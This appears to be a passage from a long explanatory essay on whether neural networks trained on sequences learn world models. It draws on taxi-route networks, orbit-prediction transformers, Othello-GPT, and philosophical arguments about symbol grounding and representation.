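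In the stronger sense, a "world model" also represents how the state changes, which for a street map means where the streets lead. Beckmann and colleagues added the activation direction for an intersection to otherwise averaged activations, gave the network a turn as input, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first among more than 4,500 candidates for 76.6% of the links they tested. Probes trained to predict the next intersection were right 89.2% of the time for starting points left out of their training.

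The evidence about streets is weaker than the evidence about position. The probes show that the information is available, but not that the network uses it. When Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller network through training, its score on the first test fell later in training while its navigation improved. They therefore treat a high score on that test as good evidence that a network has encoded the streets, but don't treat a low score as evidence that it hasn't.

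The network keeps a running record of the taxi's position, relying on its earlier estimates instead of working through the whole list of turns again. On rides of about 30 turns, erasing the position information from earlier steps cut the accuracy of reading the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%, while erasing the information about which turns the taxi had taken cut it only to 99.0%.

To reach a destination, the network also needs information about which way to go. Beckmann and colleagues found a plane in the activations, which they call the goal compass, where the angle corresponds to the compass bearing of the destination, with a median error of 18°. When they set the angle, the taxi headed roughly in the chosen direction over the next 12 turns. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of turns remained legal, but the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 turns away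 fell from 94% to 23%. The network's ability to make legal turns is therefore partly separate from its ability to head toward a destination.

### How a good map can produce bad routes

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the network's mistakes to how it stores the map. Giving each of the roughly 4,500 intersections a direction at right angles to all the others would require about 4,500 activations per layer, but the network has only 1,600, so the directions overlap. 90% of their variation lies in 244 dimensions, and the angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's is only 48° on average. This overlap does little harm when the signal for the true position is strong, but when the signal is weak and there is a lot of noise, the activations can point towards the wrong intersection. The network may then choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position.

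They could cause such errors deliberately. When they pushed the activations towards a wrong intersection, the preferred turn became illegal in up to 48% of cases, and that turn was always legal at the intersection they had pushed towards.

Intersections with the same legal turns also tend to have similar directions, so when the network confuses two intersections, the same turns are often legal at both. This limits the effect of the mistake, and the network can use its record of recent positions to recover. There are only 104 sets of legal turns, so a network could always name a legal turn by knowing which set applies, without knowing the exact intersection. Something like this happens early in training. When only 40% of intersections in the smaller network met the standard for reading position, the directions already gave exactly the right set of legal turns for 99% of intersections.

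Most mistakes occur in situations that are rare in training. The routes used to reconstruct the map joined points typically 32 turns apart, compared with 9 in training. Beckmann and colleagues ran new rides of this kind, and 8.5% included an illegal turn. More than half of these errors occurred after the taxi had made at least 60 turns and still had at least 20 to go. Such moments made up 5.4% of the new rides but 0.1% of rides like those in training. A single forced turn has little effect, but many in a row cause similar problems because they take the taxi far from its destination late in the ride.

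This also changes what the compression score means. In all 146 pairs of histories that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the activations identified the correct shared intersection after both histories, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the same pairs of 12-turn histories and changed only the destination, the score was 0.98 for destinations one to four turns away and 0.17 for destinations more than 60 turns away. A low score for this network therefore mostly reflects errors during long continuations, not a failure to represent the two histories as ending in the same place. A high score can also mislead. Very early in training, the smaller network scored 0.40 although fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on the streets, because it could make the same mistakes after both histories.

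In the strongest test of this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's direction after every turn, which gave the network its true position. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with forced detours rose from 63% to 72%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. All three improved, as the explanation predicts, but the network still failed more than a quarter of the detour rides, so much of its unreliability remained.

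### What each side has shown

Vafa and colleagues define recovery of a world model by behaviour, and by that definition the random-walk network has not recovered Manhattan, whatever is found inside it. But this doesn't show that the map inside the network is as incoherent as the one drawn from its routes. The control experiment by Vafa and colleagues ruled out randomly scattered mistakes as the cause of the incoherence, but the mistakes that Beckmann and colleagues found are systematic. They cluster late in long rides, and many are turns that would be correct somewhere else. A program that must add streets to fit such turns will draw strange streets even if the network's own map is good.

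The reply has a limit too, because a network with a faithful map may not use it reliably. Beckmann and colleagues also examined two of Teoh and colleagues' smaller networks, one trained with the extra objective and one without. Positions were about as easy to read in these as in the large network, but under the same demanding conditions the large network pointed to the wrong intersection on 1.5% of steps, compared with 0.6% and 0.2% for the smaller ones. The smaller networks were trained for longer, which may explain part of this difference.

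The reply also applies only to networks trained on random walks. The network trained on shortest routes scored 12.7%, and the one trained on shortest routes with traffic scored 17.1%, on the same measure that gave the large random-walk network 99.6%. Teleportation worked more than half the time at only 15% of intersections for the first network and 17% for the second. Both networks had a goal compass nearly as accurate as the random-walk network's, so they had learned which way to head without learning a precise map.

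Despite the figure of 12.7%, a trained probe could read the shortest-route network's position 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the method based on averages. But teleportation succeeded only 21% of the time with directions from the probe, compared with 36% with directions from the averages. Much of what the probe reads is apparently not in a form that the network uses to choose its turns.

It is also unlikely that this network saw too few examples of each street. Its training data contain about 120 million tokens, roughly 12,000 per link on the map, although busy streets appear far more often than quiet ones. Shortest routes include fewer ways to reach and leave each intersection than random walks do. The network that finds the shortest route 97% of the time has the weakest map of the three.

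## Can a network fit the path and miss the law behind it?

The taxi network trained on shortest routes found nearly perfect routes even though its map was weak. Similarly, a network can predict every position of a moving object correctly without representing what makes the object move. The simplest example is a point that moves around a circle by a fixed angle ω at each step.

Suppose we record only the point's horizontal position, x = cos θ. One step earlier the position was cos(θ − ω), and one step later it will be cos(θ + ω). These add up to 2 cos ω cos θ, so

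x(t+1) = 2 cos(ω) x(t) − x(t−1)

With ω = 30°, the positions 1 and 0.866 give 0.5 as the next position, and 0.866 and 0.5 give 0. A network that isn't given ω can calculate it from three successive positions, as long as the middle one isn't 0, and then predict every later position exactly.

The point could be a planet on a circular orbit, the tip of a clock hand or a dot in an animated drawing. The recorded numbers are the same, so perfect prediction can't show which of these produced them. But if the star's mass suddenly doubled, the planet would move to a smaller, elliptical orbit, while the clock hand would carry on as before. The formula has no term for the star's mass, so a network that has learned only the formula can't predict the planet's new orbit.

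This problem, in which several possible causes fit the same samples, is called underdetermination. More samples of the same kind don't help, because all of those causes would fit them too. Telling the causes apart requires a different kind of sample, such as orbits around stars of different masses.

Physicists rely on the same fact when they use one equation, that of the simple harmonic oscillator, to describe swinging pendulums, vibrating molecules and electrical circuits. Without damping, an oscillator's position at regular intervals obeys the formula above. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) studied transformers trained to predict this oscillator. They concluded that the transformers use a known numerical method, which multiplies the current position and velocity by a fixed 2-by-2 matrix. Even knowing the method this exactly, we can't tell from it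 whether the data came from a pendulum or a circuit.

### A test of what a network learns next

One way to distinguish two networks that predict the same paths equally well is to teach both something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use this idea in a test they call an inductive bias probe. It examines how a trained network extrapolates from a few new examples, whereas the probes described so far read activations.

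One of their test worlds is a short row of positions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) compares it to a frog that jumps between lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay". A network trained on the calls never observes the pads. To test whether it extrapolates in terms of pads, Vafa and colleagues follow four steps:

1. They give each pad a random label, 0 or 1, and label every sequence of calls according to the pad where it ends.
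2. They train a copy of the network further on 100 labelled sequences.
3. They use this copy to predict the labels of other sequences.
4. They repeat the process with new random labels until they have 100 copies.

The frog starts on the first pad. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on the second pad, so each copy should give them the same label. "Right, right" ends on the third pad, so its label should match theirs in only about half of the copies. One score measures how consistently the copies give the same label to sequences that end in the same state, and another measures how well they separate different states. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network.

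With two or three pads, the networks scored well. With five, the transformer scored only 0.48 for same states and 0.68 for different ones, although the next call it ranked highest was always legal. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

### Accurate orbits and a failed force law

In the best-known result, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach here, because a program that always predicts no movement would already account for 99.8% of the variation around each orbit's average position. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that program's for predictions one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller for predictions 100 steps ahead.

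For the inductive bias probe, simple functions of the Newtonian state (the masses and the relative positions and velocities) replaced the 0s and 1s. The network did poorly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

They then tested the network on gravity directly by training it further on 1% of the true force vectors for the planets of our solar system. It predicted the rest badly. A much cruder method, which looked up the two labelled cases closest to the true state, predicted them well.

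In a larger test, they trained the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). It found the true law every time when given the look-up method's predictions.

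Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence also fits a weaker conclusion, that the predictions follow no short formula at all. All five samples came from the same network, and a formula search returns a formula for any numbers it receives. If no short formula fits the predictions, the search will probably return a different strange formula for each sample. On either reading, the predictions don't follow Newton's law.

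A more serious worry is that a planet's mass, one of the quantities in the law, barely affects its path when the star is far heavier. The force on the planet is proportional to its mass m, but its acceleration is the force divided by m, so m cancels. The look-up method received the masses, while the network had only the paths.

Vafa and colleagues' other tests largely answer this. For our solar system, they scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses. In the larger test, the training data included two labelled points from every test orbit, enough in principle to work out the effect of the masses on that orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move and the sizes of their orbits give the ratio of the masses. The search then returned m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong.

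The researchers ran a small version of the force test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the rest. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text, so the results show a failure to recognize when the law applied rather than a failure to learn it.

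### Boards that allow the same moves

The Othello results are harder to interpret. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 20 million games, and each network's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time. The table compares three of them with untrained networks of the same design. Mamba-2 is a recent design that carries a state forward, as a recurrent network does. The last column shows how accurately each network learned a new task, judging which colour has more discs on the board.

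| Network | Same-state score | Different-state score | Accuracy on majority colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, untrained | 0.23 | 0.99 | 76% |
| Recurrent, trained on games | 0.63 | 0.80 | 79% |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75% |
| Transformer, trained on games | 0.70 | 0.62 | 96% |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.47 | 0.90 | 82% |
| Mamba-2, trained on games | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97% |

Training on games did not improve the transformer's same-state score, and it lowered its other score. But it raised the transformer's accuracy on the majority colour from 75% to 96%. The majority colour depends only on the board, so the transformer must have learned something about the board that it could reuse.

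These results can both be right because the tasks are different. Counting discs is a simple function of the squares, while the probe gives each whole board an arbitrary label. A network's activations also contain information about the moves that led to the board, and further training on only 100 examples may teach the network to rely on those moves instead of the board. The probe also covered only the first ten moves of games, so it doesn't show how the networks treat later positions.

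Vafa and colleagues found that the networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. For the transformer, the different-state score was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. When they trained networks to write out the board, the resulting boards often had some wrong squares but still gave the right set of legal moves. The frog's middle pads also share the same legal moves: left, right and stay.

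Next-token prediction could lead a network to ignore part of the board, because a square that has no effect on the next move is useless for predicting it. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why Othello networks learn such squares anyway. A square that is irrelevant now may matter in five moves, and a transformer can look back at what it computed earlier, so training also favors earlier computations that help later predictions. The network also uses the same parameters at every move, so it tends to repeat at other positions whatever it learns to compute at one. Rofin and colleagues separated these influences during training and found that squares irrelevant to the next move get almost no direct training signal but some from both indirect sources. Probes can therefore read these squares better than chance,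 though less well than the squares that matter immediately.

This fits the earlier interventions on Othello-GPT. The network can use an internal representation of the board to choose moves, and that representation can be most reliable for the parts of the board that matter for the next move.

### Why the orbit network failed

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to three design choices.

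Vafa and colleagues had given the transformer positions as tokens rather than numbers. They had divided each coordinate, which ran from −50 to 50 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. An orbit the size of the Earth's spans only about 140 bins. Each token starts with a random list of values, so neighbouring bins are as unrelated as distant ones until training brings their values closer. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the trained network's token values and recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using these values, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

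They argue that a network can't compute a force that depends on distance if its map of space is this poor. But the same network predicted positions very accurately, so it must have had good information about space in some form. They acknowledge that their probe could have missed a nonlinear map. The probe also read only the token values, before the network's layers had processed them.

To find out what makes a map form, they used a simpler task, a point moving along a sine wave. Its position follows the same formula as the point on the circle. The unexplained part of the map, 1 − R², grew roughly in proportion to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. If the number of bins doubles, keeping the map equally good therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data. With 7,000 bins, extra data eventually helped little, while cutting the number of bins to 128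 helped a great deal.

A network can take coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins, but then its small errors grow during a rollout, because each prediction becomes part of the next input. Liu and colleagues' simulated planets often fell into the Sun or flew off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to correct slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks trained on ordinary coordinates predicted better than the best networks with bins. Without noise, they could do worse than networks with bins when there was plenty of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

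These changes improved the predictions, but they did not produce Newton's law. That depended on how many past positions the network could use.

### How memory selects an ellipse or a force

When the network could use 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the gravitational force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

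A little algebra shows why a long memory favours ellipses. With the Sun at the origin and r the distance from it, every point on an elliptical orbit satisfies

r + Bx + Cy = p

for three constants B, C and p. Three positions are enough to determine the constants, and a hundred allow the network to average out noise. It can then continue the curve. The constants stay the same throughout the orbit, so they are worth computing.

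With two positions, there is too little to average. If the steps are short, Newton's laws give the next position approximately as

**r**(t+1) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t−1) − GMΔt² **r**(t)/r³

where **r** is the position, M is the Sun's mass, G is the gravitational constant and Δt is the length of a step. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. The network has to work out something like that pull because it has no other way to find how far the path bends.

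On a circular orbit, r never changes, so GMΔt²/r³ is a constant, equal to ω². The equation becomes **r**(t+1) ≈ (2 − ω²)**r**(t) − **r**(t−1). Since 2 − ω² is close to 2 cos ω for small angles, this is approximately the formula for the next point on the circle. It is Newton's law with the dependence on mass and distance reduced to a single constant. A network trained on only one circle can't recover that dependence, but a network trained on many orbits of different sizes can learn how the pull varies with distance.

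The networks with a long memory predicted more accurately, especially far ahead, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Anyone looking for a force would therefore have picked the wrong network by comparing prediction scores. The long-memory networks probably also had a world model, in the sense of a representation of state. For an undisturbed planet around a known star, the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel determine its future motion, just as position and velocity do. The two descriptions differ in how easily they can be used when something disturbs the planet.

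### When can training recover the hidden variables?

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that when several descriptions fit the data equally well, a network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) proved a theorem about when such a bias leads a network to the right one.

Suppose that some hidden variables generate the data, and that a network learns many tasks using one shared representation. In a simple case, there are two hidden variables, z₁ and z₂, each equal to +1 or −1. A representation that stores z₁ and the product z₁z₂ contains the same information as one that stores z₁ and z₂, because multiplying its two entries gives z₂. No test of accuracy can distinguish the two representations, since each is enough to solve every task.

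Representations can differ in how complicated they make the tasks. Zhang and colleagues write each function as a sum of products of variables and define its degree as the number of variables in the largest product. If a network stores z₁ and z₂, reporting z₂ has degree 1 and reporting z₁z₂ has degree 2. If it stores z₁ and z₁z₂ instead, the degrees are swapped, because it has to multiply the two stored variables to get z₂. If all tasks are equally common, no representation is simpler on average. But if tasks of low degree in the true hidden variables are more common, the representation that stores those variables is the simplest on average. By the theorem, a learner that minimizes total degree will then recover every hidden variable, though possibly in a different order or with +1 and −1 swapped.

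Training on a single task doesn't favor recovering the variables, because solving the task directly is never more complicated. A shared representation helps only when it simplifies enough tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction amounts to solving many tasks at once.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- All variables are made of bits, and every combination of the hidden variables can occur.
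- The observed data determine the hidden variables completely.
- The number of tasks grows without limit, and some of them have degree 1.
- The learner finds the solution with the lowest total degree, and its architecture measures simplicity in a way that suits the tasks.

The last assumption leaves out the difficulties of actual training, such as those with parity. The second fails for the mass of a small planet, which has almost no effect on the planet's path. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the architecture doesn't suit the tasks, the learner can end up with a scrambled version of the variables instead. To suit the architecture to the task in one example, they replaced half of the nonlinear functions in parts of a transformer with x and x². The modified transformer predicted the motion of thrown and colliding objects better at unfamiliar speeds and sizes, although both versions fitted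 the training data almost perfectly.

Under the theorem, which variables count as "true" also depends on the tasks. In Othello, the rules for legal moves are simpler when discs are labeled "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white, which fits the earlier success of linear probes for "mine" and "yours". By analogy, an ellipse may be the simplest description for a network that only continues orbits, while a force may be simpler for one that has to handle many kinds of motion.

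A network can recover a system's variables without recovering how they change. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) proves that a learner can recover how a system responds to actions if the actions vary enough in each state. For example, suppose the next state is Az + Ba, where z is the state and a is the action. If the agent always chooses a = Kz, the next state is (A + BK)z, and the learner can't separate the action's effect from what would have happened without it. The simulated orbits contain no actions.

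### Does the short-memory network know gravity?

*From Kepler to Newton* tells general readers that the improved network "begins to infer the underlying gravitational forces". This is true in a limited sense, because GM was always 1 in Liu and colleagues' simulations, which made the force per unit of mass a fixed function of position, −**r**/r³. The network never had to learn how the force depends on the star's mass, and it couldn't have done so from two positions. Those give a planet's place and approximate velocity, but a third is needed to estimate the star's pull. The remedy therefore wouldn't work unchanged on Vafa and colleagues' data, where the star's mass varied tenfold.

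It is also unclear whether the network uses the force, because Liu and colleagues used linear probes but no interventions. The force depends only on position, so a probe might read it easily from a wide network that doesn't compute it for any purpose. The lower score with 100 positions is some evidence against this possibility, since it shows that the result depends on what the network had to learn.

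Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show that a probe can be misleading on this point. They gave a program the exact state of a cart and the pole it had to swing up, but added noise to its predictions of how that state would change. Probes still read the state perfectly, but the program performed worse. They also found that some systems trained on images controlled a pendulum or a cart well even though their internal predictions were poor after a few steps. When they removed the parts of one system that had learned which actions lead to reward, and planned with its predictions alone, it did much worse on those tasks.

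An earlier study succeeded with real planets, but with more physics built in. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a network on 30 years of motion by 31 bodies in the solar system, then used symbolic regression to recover Newton's law of gravitation. They also recovered the bodies' masses from the fit. The design already included the rules that acceleration is force divided by mass and that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other. Lemos and colleagues argue that nobody can discover a theory without some such assumptions. Unlike Liu and colleagues' data, theirs also included a variety of bodies whose different masses affect one another's paths.

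Whether a network finds a law or only fits a curve therefore depends first on the data. If the quantities in the law never vary, or vary without affecting what the network observes, no learner can recover their role. If they do vary, several solutions may still predict equally well on the training distribution, and the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. In either case, the network can have a low prediction error without having learned the law.

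By this standard, the short-memory network has fitted another exactly defined target, the function −**r**/r³ at distances from about 0.1 to 3.6 in the simulation's units. This is still better than learning an ellipse, because the same function applies to every orbit in that range. If a collision knocked a planet into a new orbit of a familiar kind, the network should predict correctly again once it had two positions from after the collision, while a network with a long memory would still be using positions from the old ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect networks that represent forces to predict unfamiliar cases better, but they did not test this.

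## Does a game or a formula count as a world?

Most of the planets in the orbit experiments existed only in a simulator. Even if a network recovered Newton's law from them perfectly, a critic could still say it had modelled a set of equations and not a world, because the real world is not an exactly defined object (premise 4 of the objection). Greater accuracy would not answer this criticism, because the disagreement is about what a world model has to model.

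On a permissive view, anything that generates data can be the world. Yuan and Søgaard describe a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves relations (a homomorphism). The formal definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg is just as permissive. On a strict view, a world model must be about real things outside the data. A definition of this kind by Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul, quoted in Williams (2025), *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, requires a world model to represent entities, relations and processes in the real world and to support successful action there.

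On the strict view, a world model must represent something outside its data, and that thing must be a real object. Othello-GPT meets the first condition, because it represents the colours of the discs on the board, which appear nowhere in a list of moves. It doesn't meet the second, at least for the synthetic games, because a program generated them without a physical board or discs.

The requirement that a world consist of real things is less clear than it seems. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) point out that mental models of the real world are, more precisely, models of theories about it. Someone who pictures the planets circling the Sun is picturing the heliocentric theory, just as earlier astronomers could picture Ptolemy's epicycles.

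### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who interpret them. He compared this problem, known as the symbol grounding problem, to learning Chinese from scratch with a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words and never to the things they refer to. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the same problem arises for neural networks, which compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols. They consider referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it is about, the central one of the five things that people call "grounding".

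Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, used the problem to argue that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They call the observable part of language, such as marks or sounds, its form. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. The relation is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. Text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that no amount of text has enough information for a system to learn the relation.

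They illustrate this with two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in one speaker's place. It manages small talk, but when the other speaker describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only repeat the kind of reply that followed similar messages. It has never observed a coconut and could not pick one out from a row of objects.

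Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a later part of the story in which a bear attacks, and it produced no useful advice. Current chatbots answer such requests easily, but they are not a clean test of the argument because their developers no longer train them on form alone.

Form can constrain meaning more than the octopus story suggests. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, gave language models sentences with nonsense words in place of the content words. One model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". The remaining structure was enough for the model to recover a specific meaning. But the answer is another English sentence, so Bender and Koller could say that the model has matched one form with another.

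### What a list of moves refers to

Bender and Koller say that communicative intents can be about abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and computer file systems, so they do not require meaning to involve physical objects. Their argument therefore doesn't exclude Othello merely for being a game.

The example in "Climbing towards NLU" that is closest to Othello is the programming language Java. The paper defines the meaning of a Java program as the function that takes its inputs to its outputs. It describes a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any examples of programs running, and calls it absurd to expect that model to execute a program. By analogy, the meaning of a list of Othello moves is the position it produces. Othello-GPT computes these positions even though it was trained only on the lists.

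The analogy is imperfect, because Othello records reveal more about their meaning than program code usually does. Each move is legal in the position that the earlier moves produced, so it is partial evidence about that position. Bender and Koller discuss a similar case, which colleagues had raised with them: the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify the expected output for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could get some grounding from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. Othello-GPT needed no such equipment, since ordinary next-token prediction was enough.

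Bender and Koller could reply that the position is part of the form. They accept that a system might learn some kind of "deep syntax" from form alone, but they deny that meaning can be a relation between form and that syntax. The Myhill-Nerode theorem gives this reply some support, because it defines a state by the continuations that are legal after it. By that definition, the state of an Othello game is a fact about sequences of moves.

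But an Othello position contains more than that. When a game has ended, no continuation is legal, so all finished games are a single state under the theorem. The finished boards still differ in how many discs each player has, and so in who has won. Othello-GPT's representation of the discs therefore contains information beyond the grammar of legal moves. A network trained only on random legal games can learn the position that the moves produce, but it can't learn from those games that the player with more discs at the end wins, because nothing in them depends on that rule.

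### Can two networks ground each other?

Yuan and Søgaard go further and say their models achieve up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", meaning that a model trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board without any examples linking moves to positions. They present this as a counterexample to the arguments of Harnad and of Bender and Koller.

Their alignment experiments don't show this, because they match the activations of one model with those of another that learned from the same kind of lists. In Harnad's terms, they match two Chinese dictionaries with each other. The unsupervised method comes from machine translation research, which Bender and Koller had considered. They conceded that it would seem to contradict their conclusion if translation systems trained on unpaired texts became as accurate as those trained on paired ones, but they offered the alternative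 that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. The same answer could be given for aligned Othello models.

Yuan and Søgaard also looked at how two of their models represent individual squares. In their examples, the square whose representation was closest to that of the model's preferred move was next to it on the board. This is better evidence that the models represent the board's layout. A more direct test would be to see whether someone could place a model's 60 move tokens on the right squares of an empty board, using only the relations among the tokens.

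Lists of random legal games don't determine which square each token stands for, because the starting position looks the same after a half-turn of the board or a reflection in either long diagonal. These changes turn any of Black's four legal opening moves into the other three. Renaming every square in this way throughout a collection of random games would produce another collection that was exactly as likely. Four ways of placing the tokens on the board therefore fit the games equally well, and a method without labelled examples could only guess which one people use. The lists also don't show that the first player's discs are black.

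This ambiguity makes no difference to the game. Two people could play by post with one board turned halfway round and never disagree about a legal move or the result. The same kind of ambiguity would matter for the octopus, because confusing coconuts with mangoes has consequences outside the messages. The network has what it needs to interpret an Othello token if the token refers only to a place in the structure of the game, but not if it refers to a particular square on a wooden board.

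### When a matching structure counts as a representation

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, asks what makes a mental representation about one thing and not another, and says there is no agreed answer. Part of his own answer is structural correspondence, which holds when internal states can be paired with things in a domain so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Williams gives the example of place cells, nerve cells in a rat's brain that are each most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for adjacent places tend to be strongly connected. In some models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short path before the rat moves.

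Such matches are easy to find. If neurons differed slightly in colour, someone could pair them with objects in the room so that darker neurons went with heavier objects. The neurons would not represent weight, because nothing in the brain responds to their colour. Williams also imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to those internal distances, the patterns would not represent the asteroids, because the asteroids have nothing to do with whether the frog catches a fly.

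Following Shea, Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence. The system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and its success at some task must depend on how well those relations match the domain. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes a similar point with a map of Toronto. A person exploits the information in the map by using it to find their way, but not by using it to soak up spilled milk.

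The interventions on Othello-GPT are good evidence of exploitation. Changing the model's internal board changes its moves, which are legal only if the internal board matches the real position. Beckmann and colleagues argue that TaxiGPT meets the same standard, because it encodes intersections and streets, and "teleporting" the taxi changes its turns as expected.

TaxiGPT's activations also correspond to the city's geography in a way that the network may not exploit. A linear function of the activation directions for intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of intersections left out of the fitting, with an R² of 0.988. The same method was much less accurate on an untrained network. But Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the network uses this geographical layout. Their evidence that it uses spatial information comes from the goal compass. Under Shea's requirement, the accurate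 coordinates alone don't show that the network represents where the intersections are.

### What Williams concludes about language models

Language models raise a further difficulty, because the structure of text often resembles the structure of the world. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues found that language models' activations for colour words partly mirror the similarities between the colours. Williams points out that the models may be relying only on a match between their activations and the way people use the words. "Turquoise" and "navy" appear in similar contexts partly because the colours are similar, so a model that represents patterns of use would match the colours as a side effect.

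Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people had heard yet. A language model that still named Warsaw as the capital would be wrong about Poland, even though it had correctly predicted the most likely next word. Williams argues that training determines which standard applies. Next-token prediction rewards probable words, whether or not they are true. Training on human ratings can reward answers because they are true, which gives the model a task that involves the world.

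A model trained only to predict text could still represent the world to help it do so. Williams proposes an experiment to test this. The city most often mentioned with a country is probably not always its capital, as with Australia and Sydney. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the true capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improved its performance more.

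Chen and colleagues ran part of such an experiment in 2023. They shifted two language models' activations for city names away from the values that a probe associated with the cities' true coordinates. The models became worse at naming the country each city is in. Williams finds this suggestive but incomplete, because the researchers did not compare this intervention with changes to the word statistics. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had been trained only to predict text.

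Williams (*Mind & Language*, 2026) concludes that it is "a live empirical possibility" that language models trained on text represent the real world. Training on text doesn't rule this out in principle, but finding a structure in the model that matches the world's isn't enough to establish it.

### One structure, many domains

Exploitation excludes the asteroids, but it doesn't distinguish between domains with exactly the same structure. For example, the network that learned addition with remainders after division by 113 received each number as an unrelated symbol. If we multiply every number in the addition table by 5 and take remainders, every correct sum remains correct, because a + b = c implies 5a + 5b = 5c. This holds for any multiplier from 1 to 112. Multiplying leaves 0 unchanged, but nothing in the table distinguishes the symbol for 1 from the symbol for 5. The table therefore fits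 112 ways of matching symbols to numbers, and the network would succeed equally well under all of them.

If structure and use leave several candidates for what a state represents, something else must decide between them, and Coelho Mollo and Millière look to the system's history. On their account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and if evolution or learning selected it for doing so. The connection can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts are about it because they learned of it from others, and a language model can be connected to it in the same way by learning from people. Their account also implies that a network that acquired exactly the same parameters as a trained one by chance would represent nothing, even though probes and interventions could not distinguish the two.

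Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this account to Othello-GPT and conclude that its internal board is about the state of the game. They argue that training selected those activations because they carried information about the position, and that the position determines whether the activations are correct. They add that games are a special case, with fixed pieces and explicit rules, and that language models probably develop such representations from next-token prediction only in limited domains.

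TaxiGPT is a harder case. A program generated its training walks by moving through a stored graph that people had built from Manhattan's streets. If New York closed a street, the network would predict walks through the old graph as well as before, but it would be wrong about the city. By Williams's standard of success, the network represents the graph. One could argue that it also represents Manhattan, because the graph carries information about the city, but training never corrected the network for mismatches between the graph and the city.

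On these accounts, a representation can be about a game. Premise 4 therefore allows Othello-GPT to have a world model in the permissive sense, but it limits what that model is a model of.

### Is tracking a world the same as understanding it?

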